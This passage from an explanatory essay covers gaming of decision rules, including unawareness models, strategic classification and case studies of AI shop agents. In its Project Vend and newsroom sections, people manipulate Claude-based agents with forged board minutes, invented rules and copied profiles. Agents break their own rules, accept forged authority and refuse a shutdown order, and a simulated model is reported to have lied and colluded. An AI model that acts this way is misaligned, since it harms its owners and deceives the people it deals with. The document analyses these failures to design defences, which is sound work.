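If a bank sees no new tricks for a few years, applicants may have run out of them, or they may equally have no reason to look for one under the current rule. If the bank starts to check credit limits, or doubles the size of its loans, applicants' incentives change, and they may start using tricks that had been available all along.

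Real discovery is likely to be slower and more expensive than in Schipper's model. He assumes that players care only about the current round, so that they have no reason to influence what others learn. But a fraudster with a good trick has good reason to save it for a large loan. Schipper also assumes that players who discover a new outcome understand what it is worth to them, though he notes that Röntgen discovered X-rays without realising at once that the radiation was harmful.

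The bank may also fail to notice that something new has happened. Schipper requires that, at the end of a round, a player consider possible only endings that pay what she received. No ending in the bank's game pays −4, so the bank has to revise its view. If its game had included a recession that costs it 4, it could have blamed the recession and discovered nothing. Foo and Schipper call such imagined histories "delusions" and add a condition to exclude them, because a basic theorem about strategies fails without it. A real bank could make this mistake, since some loans default every month for ordinary reasons.

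### Placeholders for a move nobody can name

A designer who suspects a gap in her list can add "something else" to it. Halpern and Rêgo call this a *virtual move*, meaning a move that a player believes someone can make but that she can't describe. The player then fills in what she expects to follow it or, if she has no idea, assigns payoffs directly. They compare this to a chess program, which searches a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position it reaches. In their example, a country that believes its enemy has a new technology, but can't imagine what it is, may be more willing to make peace.

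A placeholder for an unknown action can also give a player a reason to explore. Schipper describes two players who always receive the same payoff. One of them can end the game immediately, which gives each player 4, or continue and choose an option that, as far as he knows, is certain to give each player 3. He stops if he thinks he knows every move, but if he suspects that the other player could then do "something" and rates it highly enough, he continues and finds out what it is.

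The player's choice now depends on how highly he rates the placeholder. A chess program scores a position using experience of many similar ones, but the player has never seen what the placeholder stands for. Schipper says he offers no theory of how players evaluate these imaginary endings and takes the payoffs as given.

In the bank's case, let $q$ be the chance that the applicant has some unlisted move and uses it, and let $x$ be the bank's payoff if she does. Otherwise the bank expects her to pay off her debt, which is worth 6. The program then beats the staff if

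$$6(1-q) + qx > 3.$$

If $q$ is 10%, the program is the better choice unless $x$ is below −24. If $q$ is 30%, that threshold rises to −4. The bank's records contain neither $q$ nor $x$, and a manager who wants a particular answer can pick values that produce it.

The formula is more useful in reverse. Suppose the bank caps the amount that the program can lend before a person looks at the results, so that no trick, listed or not, can cost the bank more than 20. With $x = -20$, the program is still better as long as $q$ is below 3/26, or about 11.5%. The designers still have to guess, but only whether the chance of an unlisted move is above or below that figure.

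### Making room for a new possibility

When the bank discovers a new trick, it has to revise what it already believed. Suppose an applicant's ratio falls suddenly from 50% to 25%. The bank knows of three explanations: she repaid debt from savings (60%), a relative repaid it for her (30%), or the record is wrong (10%). Then a clerk finds out that people get their limits raised. The bank decides that this explains 20% of such cases, so it has to reduce the combined probability of the other three explanations by 20 percentage points.

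Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep their proportions. If $P$ is the old probability and $P'$ the new one, then for any two possibilities $s$ and $t$ on the old list,

$$\frac{P'(s)}{P'(t)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(t)}.$$

The three explanations fall to 48%, 24% and 8%, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The bank has added a possibility and scaled the others down, which is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian updating, where possibilities are removed and the rest are scaled up. If the bank later found that the card companies had stopped raising limits, ordinary updating would return the three explanations to 60%, 30% and 10%.

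Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. One is that discovering new options doesn't change a person's taste for risk, so someone who prefers a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100 will still prefer it afterwards. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* derives similar rules for people who act on probabilities, without assuming that they maximise expected utility.

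In an earlier draft of *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø separate the discovery of new acts and new consequences from the discovery of new links between familiar ones. Only new acts and consequences make the person's world larger. When she discovers a new link, she already knew of the act and the consequence but thought it impossible that one would lead to the other. The clerk's discovery may well be of this kind. Everyone at the bank knew that people phone card companies and that ratios go down, but nobody had connected the two facts. Designers can look for missing links more systematically than for moves they can't picture, because they can go through pairs of things they already know.

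The rule can't be used to predict which possibility will turn up next or to decide how much probability it should get. The 20% was the bank's own estimate, and 2% or 70% would also have satisfied the equation. Even the fixed proportions can be wrong. If the bank had been mistaking raised limits for repayment from savings, most of the 20 points should come out of the 60% for savings, and the probabilities of the other two explanations should barely change. A new possibility often changes how one interprets the old evidence, and adversarial adaptation makes this more likely because people who game a score try to look like people who have improved.

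Karni and Vierø (2014) extend the approach to people who expect to discover something they can't yet imagine. From such a person's choices, they derive how likely she thinks a discovery is and what utility she assigns to the unknown consequence, even though that consequence may not exist. These two numbers correspond roughly to the bank's missing $q$ and $x$. But the derivation only recovers the numbers a person already acts on, and doesn't show that they are sound. A reckless bank and a timid one could both choose consistently and still disagree about whether to use the program.

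### Who has the complete list?

The designers in the example couldn't have drawn up the table, because they hadn't thought of its last row. Yet the theory starts from that table. Halpern and Rêgo describe the modeller as omniscient and require the modeller's game to contain every player and every move. Foo and Schipper start with one tree of all physical moves and cut branches to get each player's view. They note that this implies an objective set of rules. Schipper's proof that discovery eventually stops requires a finite number of possible views. If people can keep inventing moves, the proof doesn't apply, and a bank may never stop being surprised.

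These models therefore describe people who know only part of a list that someone else has in full. Schipper quotes the economist George Shackle, who complained in 1972 that game theory leaves no room for surprise because it assumes players know everything that can happen. Schipper answers that games with unawareness can model novelty and surprise. That is true for the players, but nothing in the game surprises the modeller.

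The defenders have a reasonable answer to this. Schipper presents the discovery process as a tool for the analyst and doesn't claim that players could write it down. Much of the applied work concerns cases where one side does know more. For example, an insurer may know of risks that a customer has never considered, and an economist who also knows them can ask which ones the insurer will mention in the contract. Halpern and Rêgo also extend their framework to subjective games that have little to do with the real one, and their theorem still holds. A designer can therefore write down the game as she sees it, put placeholders where she suspects gaps, and work out her best policy without access to the modeller's game. But she can't work out the figure she would most like to have, which is how much that policy will lose in the real game.

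She can still estimate it by taking the modeller's place for a while. Once the bank's designers know about raised limits, they can build a version of the program as if they didn't, have testers use the trick against it, and record how much the bank would lose and how long its staff take to notice. Repeating this for twenty known tricks would give them a range of values for $x$ based on test results rather than a manager's judgment, and automated search could add new tricks to the list. The estimate will probably be too low, since the listed tricks are there partly because somebody was able to spot them.

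## Why an agent's behaviour cannot all be written by hand

A designer who discovers a trick usually writes a rule against it. The bank can tell its program to ignore any credit limit increase from the past six months, and the building's owner can tell the guard not to open the door to anyone. In both cases the behaviour is *hand-written*, meaning that the designer decides in advance what the agent will do in a given situation and puts that decision into code or a language model's instructions.

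The argument against relying on hand-written rules is that new situations arise faster than anyone can write rules for them. People can work out what a fixed rule misses and switch to the easiest action it doesn't cover. The designer usually learns of that action only after it has caused her a loss. If she writes a much wider rule in advance, she turns away honest people. Each of these claims is partly true, and a designer can often estimate how far each applies in her own case.

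### Too many situations

Suppose the bank records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. These can combine in $2^{20}$ ways, a little over a million, and ten more facts take the number past a billion. Nobody will write a separate rule for each combination, but a single rule such as "lend below 30%", or even "refuse everyone", is a complete policy because it covers every applicant.

Most of the work in writing rules by hand is handling exceptions. A recent rise in an applicant's credit limits is a warning sign, unless the card company raised everybody's limits that month or the applicant has just had a large pay rise. Exceptions also interact, because a hundred rules make 4,950 pairs, and the two rules in any pair might conflict for the same applicant. The number of situations therefore matters less than how often a sensible general rule gives the wrong answer. When people are trying to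 get around the rules, this happens more often than you would estimate from old files, because they look for cases where a rule is wrong.

Economists met the same difficulty in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract, which doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of what they would like to include. People still manage to work under them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying boxes across a room when a vase appears in its path. A human employee would walk round the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason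 to avoid it.

The comparison explains where the gaps come from. But nobody in that example is trying to get the vase broken, whereas a customer who wants free goods looks for gaps.

Language models have learned a good deal of an employee's common sense from their training text. This fills many gaps in the handwritten rules, but it also gives people a new way to deceive an agent. Falsely claiming that head office has changed the rules has no effect on an ordinary vending machine, but an agent that takes company rules and orders from above into account will sometimes believe it.

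### Finding the edge of a rule

An applicant who can adjust her ratio and reapply can find the bank's 30% line even if the bank keeps it secret. She tries 50% and is refused, tries 25% and gets the loan, then tries a figure in between. Each answer halves the range, so seven applications find the line to within one percentage point. The bank can slow her down by charging for applications or making her wait between them. A rule that combines many features is harder to work out, as it was for the Kenyan participants who couldn't see their app's weights. People learn a boundary fastest when attempts are free and answers are immediate, as in a chat.

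What they do next depends on the *manipulation cost*, the cost to a person of changing their observed behaviour from what they would naturally do. Suppose a loan is worth $300 to an applicant. Getting her limits raised costs her $20 in time and trouble, borrowing a relative's account costs $60, and a broker who knows another way charges $400. If the bank blocks the first trick, she spends $60 on the second and still gets the loan, but if it blocks both, she gives up. Repairs can therefore work even though the list of tricks is never complete, as long as every remaining trick costs more than the loan is worth. They stop working when somebody finds a new trick that costs $30, and even if it took that person a week to invent, others may be able to learn it by reading a message.

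The complaint that repairs come too late can also be put in numbers. If $r$ people a day use a trick, each use costs the designer $\ell$, and she needs $T$ days to notice and stop it, she loses

$$L = r \, \ell \, T.$$

At $40 each, five people a day cost her $2,000 over ten days. She can't write a rule against the trick until she knows about it, but she can reduce $\ell$ and $T$ beforehand without knowing what the trick will be. Testers can also find some tricks before deployment, when no real money is lost.

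Whether a wider rule is worth turning away some honest users depends on how much money a trick loses and an honest sale earns. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 requests a month, 20 of them tricks, and a wider rule stops 18 of the tricks but also turns away 49 of the 980 honest customers. If an honest sale earns $2, the rule costs the shop $98 a month. It saves $540 if each trick costs the shop $30, but only $90 if each costs $5, so the shopkeeper should adopt it only in the first case.

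### A shop that customers could talk to

The fullest public record of people working against an agent with written instructions comes from a small shop in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a version of Anthropic's language model Claude run the shop, which consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices, email its supplier and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Its instructions were short. It had to make a profit by stocking popular products, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it shouldn't order far more than the shop could hold.

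In *Project Vend*, the software developer Willison says that when he read this set-up, he first thought of gullibility and wondered whether Anthropic's staff could resist tricking the machine. An outsider could foresee the kind of trouble from the instructions alone, though not its particular forms. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke. Others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest fall in value came when Claudius bought a large number of cubes to sell at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, then used other people's codes to argue down prices it had already quoted, and got some goods free. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within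 days.

Claudius also lost money without being tricked. It passed up $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. But it also showed an employee's common sense when it turned down orders for sensitive items and refused to explain how to make harmful substances, though its short instructions covered neither.

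Andon Labs ran similar machines elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven, with more than 500 users, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that people usually tried to fool each deployment several times a day. One agent announced a happy hour at which everything cost $1. A customer who saw nothing he wanted asked whether he could buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer asked for $50,000 of credit at the same rate, for $1,000, and then got the agent's permission to pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

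A rule against discounts wouldn't have covered credit. But Andon Labs also reports that its agents gave discounts when their instructions explicitly forbade it, and adding another rule wouldn't have prevented that. A language model processes its instructions as text alongside the customer's pleas, so the pleas can override them. If the same rule is built into the checkout software, nothing the customer types can change it. Project Vend is therefore good evidence that people keep looking for weaknesses in an agent, but weaker evidence that written rules can't cover every case, because the agent often broke the rules it had.

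### More rules and a supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the partners moved Claudius to newer versions of Claude and gave it better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and suppliers, compare prices in a web browser, and create payment links to collect money before ordering. Its instructions required it to check the price and delivery time first when a request came in. The partners also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed approval and that no item should have a profit margin below 50%.

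The shop's weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. The checks made prices higher and waits longer, but Claudius could keep the promises it made. These checks were written by hand, and they worked, mainly against honest mistakes. For example, an agent that looks up the cost of a tungsten cube before quoting a price won't accidentally sell it at a loss to any customer.

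The supervisor's record is harder to read:

| After the supervisor arrived | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | down by about 80% |
| Items given away | down by half |
| Refunds | tripled |
| Store credits | doubled |
| Requests for leniency refused | over 100 |
| Requests for leniency approved | about eight for each refusal |

Cash thus approved roughly eight requests in nine, or more than 800. A discount gives up part of the price, but a refund or credit gives up all of it, so the fall in discounts overstates the saving. We can't tell from the figures whether customers learned to ask for refunds or the two agents began offering them once discounts needed a reason. Anthropic suggests that the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive, and notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. A second agent running on the same model is likely to be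 deceived by the same story.

The 80% cannot be credited to the supervisor alone either. The models, tools and instructions changed during the same months, and no shop ran without a supervisor for comparison. The customers were changing too. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for deals, which the company says was largely because they "moved on to other tricks". Some of these tricks did not involve asking for a discount. Someone offered Claudius a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted the same way, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected the real chief executive.

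The partners had added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, such as a filter to detect it, and they welcomed the attempts as free testing. The record shows what determined people can do to an agent without such defences. Ordinary customers would have tried less hard, though people who could gain more than snacks might have tried harder.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

When the tricks at Anthropic's office slowed down, the company lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), by one of the newspaper's columnists, describes what happened. The trial began in mid-November 2025 with the older version of Claudius and no supervisor. The machine had no sensors or locks, so payment depended on honesty and a camera. Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced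 New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* reports that it told one journalist it wouldn't order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for a period that was supposed to end the same day. A colleague then told Claudius that charging for goods broke a company rule, which he had made up, about disclosing people's identities, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation for "marketing purposes", some wine and a live fish, and gave them away. At that point it was more than $1,000 in debt. The figure in the article's headline is hundreds of dollars, and the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

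After a week Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Cash in charge. Cash stopped the free goods, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then returned with a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also brought minutes of a board meeting that never happened, in which the board suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

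Inventing a board became useful only after the designers tried to repair the shop by adding a chief executive whom a board could overrule. They told Claudius to obey the chief executive but gave it no way to check who else held authority, and Long found the gap within two weeks.

Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation, that the conversation had grown so long that Claudius lost track of its goals and rules. If so, a larger memory or regular reminders would help, and Andon Labs did find that reminding its agents about profit kept them on task. But reminders wouldn't help if Claudius remembered its instructions and believed the board had changed them. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right, because the conversation was already long when Claudius received the forged papers.

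### Newer agents in 2026

Later trials suggest that the same tricks work less well on newer systems. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a conference while about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break it. One journalist forged an official-looking request on a hotel's notepaper, naming senior staff. Vendo rejected it, and also refused to buy guns, marijuana and edible insects.

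Refusing all three kinds of goods is safe, but somebody planning a conference menu might want the insects. Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut down and hand control back to a person. That was right if the journalist had no authority to give the order, but an agent that can't tell real orders from false ones will eventually refuse a real one. Ordinary use caused Vendo's worst problems. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It also bought everything in a rush the night before. Andon Labs' chief executive told *Fortune* that he doubted people could run the vending machine much better, but he was talking about his own product, and the journalists made only a few attempts.

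Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. When a reporter from NBC News (2026) asked for a discount on a candle, Luna said no. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September. Customers' tricks are an unlikely cause, since the visiting journalist found no other customers there. He had to buy his drink from Luna by telephone because the clerk at the counter wasn't allowed to sell it to him. The designers chose that procedure for the experiment, and it inconveniences every honest customer.

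Even a well-written rule gives no protection if the agent doesn't look it up. One of Luna's employees came in late, left the shop unattended and charged snacks to the shop's card. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, had lost track of it, and the lateness continued until Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules.

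### The car that always stops

The shop had many rules and ingenious opponents, but a driverless car that stops for anyone in the road has one rule that everybody understands, so exploiting it takes no ingenuity. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does.

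With invented numbers, say that crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and getting hit costs her 1,000. If the approaching car stops with probability $q$, she gains by stepping out when

$$q - 1000(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \frac{1000}{1001} \approx 99.9\%.$$

A human driver might be looking at a phone, so a pedestrian waits unless she can see the car slowing down. If she knows that a car always stops, $q$ is 1 and she can walk. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to cross in front of cautious automated cars with impunity. He thinks this could help make cities better for walking, but that slow journeys could put people off using the cars. If 30 people on a route each delay the car by ten seconds, its passengers arrive five minutes late.

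In practice $q$ never quite reaches 1. Whatever its policy, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs roughly 14 metres to stop on a dry road after its brakes take hold, so stepping out right in front of one remains dangerous. People also need time to learn that the cars behave differently. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, and pedestrians mostly treated the apparently empty car like any other. But a single encounter gives a person no chance to learn such a car's policy, and Millard-Ball's prediction is about people who meet these cars every day.

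Developers have moved away from pure caution. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive because busy San Francisco streets required it. That fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, since some of the assertiveness is aimed at other drivers and Waymo's description doesn't show how often pedestrians had been taking advantage. A proper test would count how often pedestrians step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars on the same streets, and check whether the difference grows as pedestrians get used to the driverless ones.

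The designer can't fix the rule by having the car sometimes fail to stop, because that would kill people. She can have it edge forward while the road is clear, so that fewer people start to cross, or the city can put up railings. She may also keep the exploitable rule and accept the delays. The rule guarantees that the car will do everything it can to avoid killing someone, without having to predict why anyone is in the road.

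### Limits that need no list of tricks

A shop can use the same kind of protection by limiting what an action can lead to, instead of listing the actions people might try. Andon Labs' best defence was to have a person make the final purchase. Its agents used to see only the names of Slack users, so some people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and convinced an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs lost nothing, because the person making the purchase could stop the sale just by knowing that a MacBook costs more than $5, even without knowing that profiles could be copied.

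The shop's other limits can be tested the same way, by asking what a successful liar could still take. Payment before ordering stops customers from ordering goods and then refusing to pay, but not from paying $5 for a MacBook. Preventing that requires a price floor, so that the checkout rejects any price below what the item cost the shop. A price floor doesn't limit refunds or credit, which is where the losses grew under Cash. To cover all of these, the checkout software could add up refunds, credits and sales below cost, and cap the total at, say, $50 a week. Long's forged minutes might still have convinced both agents, but the newsroom would have got only $50 of free snacks before the checkout started charging again.

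This works only if the agents can't change the limit. In the newsroom, the ban on free goods was only Cash's decision, and it ended as soon as Cash accepted the forged minutes. The limit also has to apply to total spending. Wilkins reports that the newsroom's Claudius started with $1,000. People approved its orders at first, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without asking. Twelve bad orders at $80 come to $960, so that cap protected almost none of the money. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so either the limit didn't apply to that purchase or somebody waived it.

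Identity checks would have stopped the copied profile, but not the invented company rule, because the man who invented it was who he said he was but had no authority over prices. The software would have to record which people may change which things, and ignore everyone else, however good their documents look. Someone has to keep that record up to date, and when the one authorised person is on holiday, the agent can't tell a real emergency request from a forged one.

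Much of the burden of such limits falls on honest people. A customer with a faulty $60 item has to wait if the week's $50 has run out. Payment in advance moves the risk from the shop to the buyer, who has to trust an agent that may lose the order, as Vendo did. A price floor stops the shop from clearing stale stock. Human approval takes time and adds to the wage bill, and after hundreds of sensible requests the approver may stop reading them.

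The limits also cover only the harms that somebody thought to measure. The illegal onion contract was for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260, which many spending caps would allow. A spending cap also doesn't stop people from taking food out of an unlocked fridge, or the agent from telling a customer that it has left cash for her beside the machine, as Claudius did in the newsroom. Losses under the cap can continue for years, at up to $2,600 a year in the $50 example. A designer therefore still has to list the kinds of loss to limit, but there are far fewer of these than ways to cause them, and she can find most of the kinds in her own accounts.

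Within those limits, the agent still has to decide what to tell each customer, and if rules can't settle every case, it will have to rely on what it has learned. But learned behaviour has gaps too. Claudius was a learned system, and Anthropic suspects that many of its mistakes came from training to be helpful, which left it acting like a friend who wants to be nice. Training for profit could cause the opposite problem. In July 2026 Andon Labs published results from a simulated vending business run by a newer model, Claude Opus 5. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) repeats TechCrunch's summary that the model "lied and colluded" its way to the best result so far. An owner who had worried only about generous agents would have had no rule against lying or collusion, and she can't find such a gap by reading the learned policy, as she could with a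 written rule. She has to test the agent with people, or good imitations of them.

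## Choosing a decision rule with people's response in view

A bank that knows how much money and effort applicants need to change their scores can work out how they will respond to a rule before deploying it. It can then compare rules by the behaviour each would produce instead of by their results on past applications. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*. The leader, here the bank, makes a *commitment* by fixing a policy first, and the followers, here the applicants, see the policy and respond.

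### A cut-off that allows for the response

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, ten at each whole-number score from 0 to 99. Those who start at 50 or above will repay and deserve the loan, and the others won't. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant, and the effort of raising a score by one point subtracts 0.1 from that. Raising a score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. An applicant will therefore add up to ten points if doing so gets her the loan, assuming she makes the effort even when her net gain is zero.

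Based on its old files, the bank would choose a cut-off of 50. Once it announces that cut-off, everyone who starts between 40 and 49 raises their score to 50, and the bank lends to 100 people who won't repay. With a cut-off of 60, only people who start at 50 or above can reach it, so the bank accepts all 500 applicants who will repay and nobody else.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, put this in a general form. An applicant with file $x$ can present a different file $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. The bank's rule $f$ gives each file a 1 (accept) or a 0 (refuse), and the applicant presents the file that serves her best:

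$$\Delta_f(x) \in \arg\max_y \; \big[f(y) - c(x,y)\big].$$

The bank looks for the rule that is right most often once people have responded:

$$\max_f \; \Pr\big[f(\Delta_f(x)) = h(x)\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the correct decision for the original file. (Hardt and colleagues label the outcomes −1 and 1, so acceptance is worth 2 in their version.) Because the correct decision depends only on the original file, the model treats every change as gaming.

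Brückner and Scheffer had studied a similar game in 2011. Hardt and colleagues say that Brückner and Scheffer evaluated a rule on the training sample, whereas they themselves evaluate it on the whole population from which the sample was drawn.

### When a computer can find the best rule

The search is easy if the cost is *separable*, meaning that it has the form

$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

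In the simplest case, every file has a price, and an applicant who wants a more expensive file pays the difference. If a school favours children from homes with many books, parents with 50 books can buy 50 more to reach 100. Everyone who games such a rule will present the cheapest file that the school accepts, so only the price of that file matters. The school can therefore replace a complicated rule with a cut-off on price, which leaves a single number to find. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled examples, this method gets as close as the school likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against people who respond.

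That best accuracy may still be poor. The theorem would still hold if each point of score cost 0.01 instead of 0.1, but every applicant would then find it worthwhile to reach any cut-off up to 99. Such a cut-off would admit everyone and be right half the time.

Hardt and colleagues extend the method to people who have several ways to change their files, each with its own cost function, and who use the one with the lowest cost. This is a reasonable way to model a set of known tricks, but the running time grows quickly with the number of tricks. With $m$ examples and $k$ cost functions, it is of order $m^k$, or about $10^{15}$ steps for 1,000 examples and five cost functions. The designer also has to supply the cost functions.

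*Strategic Classification* proves that, for general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is *NP-hard*, even if the designer knows the correct decision for every person. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. But "nearly optimal" here means within a margin that shrinks as the population grows, so a fast method that always gets within, say, 5% of the best could still exist. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that even the best linear rule for a given sample can be NP-hard to find when applicants differ arbitrarily in how much they want each outcome, though it leaves open whether some other learning method would be efficient.

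Approximate methods can do well in simulation. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reuses the data from Hardt and colleagues' original experiment on spam in a Brazilian social network. A standard classifier was right 81% of the time when nobody adapted to it, but only about 54% of the time when spammers did. A classifier trained to anticipate the response recovered to about 80%, except at the lowest values of one parameter in the cost formula. The spam was real, but the spammers' responses were simulated with that formula, which was also used to train the second classifier. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy a correct prediction of the response can recover, but it doesn't test how hard that prediction is to make.

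### Who pays for the tougher rule

The cut-off of 60 classifies everyone correctly, but people who start between 50 and 59 must now buy points to reach it, even though they were already deserving. The table shows what each group spends in the example.

| Cut-off | Undeserving people accepted | Spent by the undeserving | Spent by the deserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 55 | 0 |
| 55 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
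| 60 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Total spending is the same in every row, but a tougher cut-off shifts it from people gaming the score to the deserving applicants the bank wants as customers. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 55 prevents 50 bad loans and costs these applicants 15, while raising it from 55 to 60 prevents another 50 but costs them a further 40.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that a deserving person must pay to get accepted the *social burden*:

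$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y = 1\Big],$$

where $y=1$ marks a deserving person. In the example it is 0 at a cut-off of 50, 0.03 at 55 and 0.11 at 60. They prove that if an institution becomes more accurate than it would be with the rule that ignores people's response, the burden must rise. Such an institution can improve only by raising its cut-off, and a higher cut-off never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone. They conclude that the best choice will usually lie between the two extremes. After a natural disaster, for instance, an aid organisation can't ask people in need to go to great lengths to prove it, but it also can't afford to give much of its aid to people who are gaming its rule.

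The proof relies on the cost depending only on a person's file, so that each extra point is equally hard to gain for a deserving and an undeserving applicant with the same file. Real institutions can sometimes do better. An applicant with a job can easily show a payslip, whereas someone without one has to forge it. If the bank asks for payslips, its decisions may become more accurate with little burden on honest people, except those paid in cash.

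The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examine 301,536 American credit scores and find that black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher cut-off then widens the gap between what the two groups must spend to qualify. However, the study assumes the cost of raising a score by one point, and the data don't show anyone responding to a new cut-off.

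The same change may also cost some people more than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) gives the example that richer families can more easily afford courses that prepare students for American college entrance exams. Suppose that half the applicants at each score are poorer and pay 0.2 per point, so they can add only five points. A cut-off of 60 sorts the richer applicants perfectly but wrongly refuses 25 deserving poorer ones, who start between 50 and 54. A cut-off of 55 sorts the poorer applicants perfectly but wrongly accepts 25 undeserving richer ones. At 57, the bank wrongly accepts 15 richer people and wrongly refuses 10 poorer ones. Every cut-off from 55 to 60 leads to 25 mistakes, so the bank's choice among them affects only who benefits or suffers from those mistakes.

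Hu and colleagues prove that in their model, if the bank must use one rule for both groups, anyone its best rule wrongly refuses is from the group with higher costs, and anyone it wrongly accepts is from the group with lower costs.

Hu and colleagues find cases where subsidizing the poorer applicants' costs leaves both groups worse off. This can happen in the cut-off example. Suppose the bank minds refusing a good borrower more than accepting a bad one, so it sets the cut-off at 55. It then offers to pay half of the poorer applicants' costs. Everyone now pays 0.1 per point, so the bank can raise the cut-off to 60 and make no mistakes. Richer applicants who start between 45 and 49 lose their loans. The same poorer applicants get loans as before, but one who starts at 54 now spends 0.6 instead of 0.2. No applicant gains, but the bank does if its mistakes were costing it more than the subsidy.

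### Rewarding improvement

So far, added points have changed only the score. Suppose instead that people gain points by paying off debt, and that anyone who reaches 50 this way will repay the loan. With a cut-off of 50, the 100 people who raise their scores from the 40s become good borrowers, and the bank makes 600 good loans. With a cut-off of 60, they can't afford to reach it, so the bank makes only 500 good loans, and people in the 50s still spend 55 on points that the bank doesn't need. To choose between 50 and 60, the bank has to know whether people are gaming the score or becoming better borrowers, but in both cases it sees the same cluster of applicants at exactly 50.

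One reply to the objection about burden is therefore to reward things that change only when people really improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2020) worked on rules that encourage improvement. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this aim with making a classifier robust to manipulation.

A result by Hu and colleagues suggests how a designer might steer applicants' responses. If a rule adds up points for several features, and improving each feature has a constant cost per unit, applicants put all their effort into the feature that gives the most points per unit of cost. Suppose paying off $100 of debt earns 2 points at a cost of 0.2, or 10 points per unit of cost, while phoning a card company to raise a credit limit earns 1 point at a cost of 0.05, or 20 points per unit. Applicants will phone the card company. If the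 bank cuts the reward for a higher limit to less than half a point, they will pay off debt instead.

The drawback is that a high limit may have been a useful sign of a reliable borrower, at least among people who weren't trying to raise theirs. The bank also has to know both costs, and the calculation changes if somebody finds a cheap way to hide a debt.

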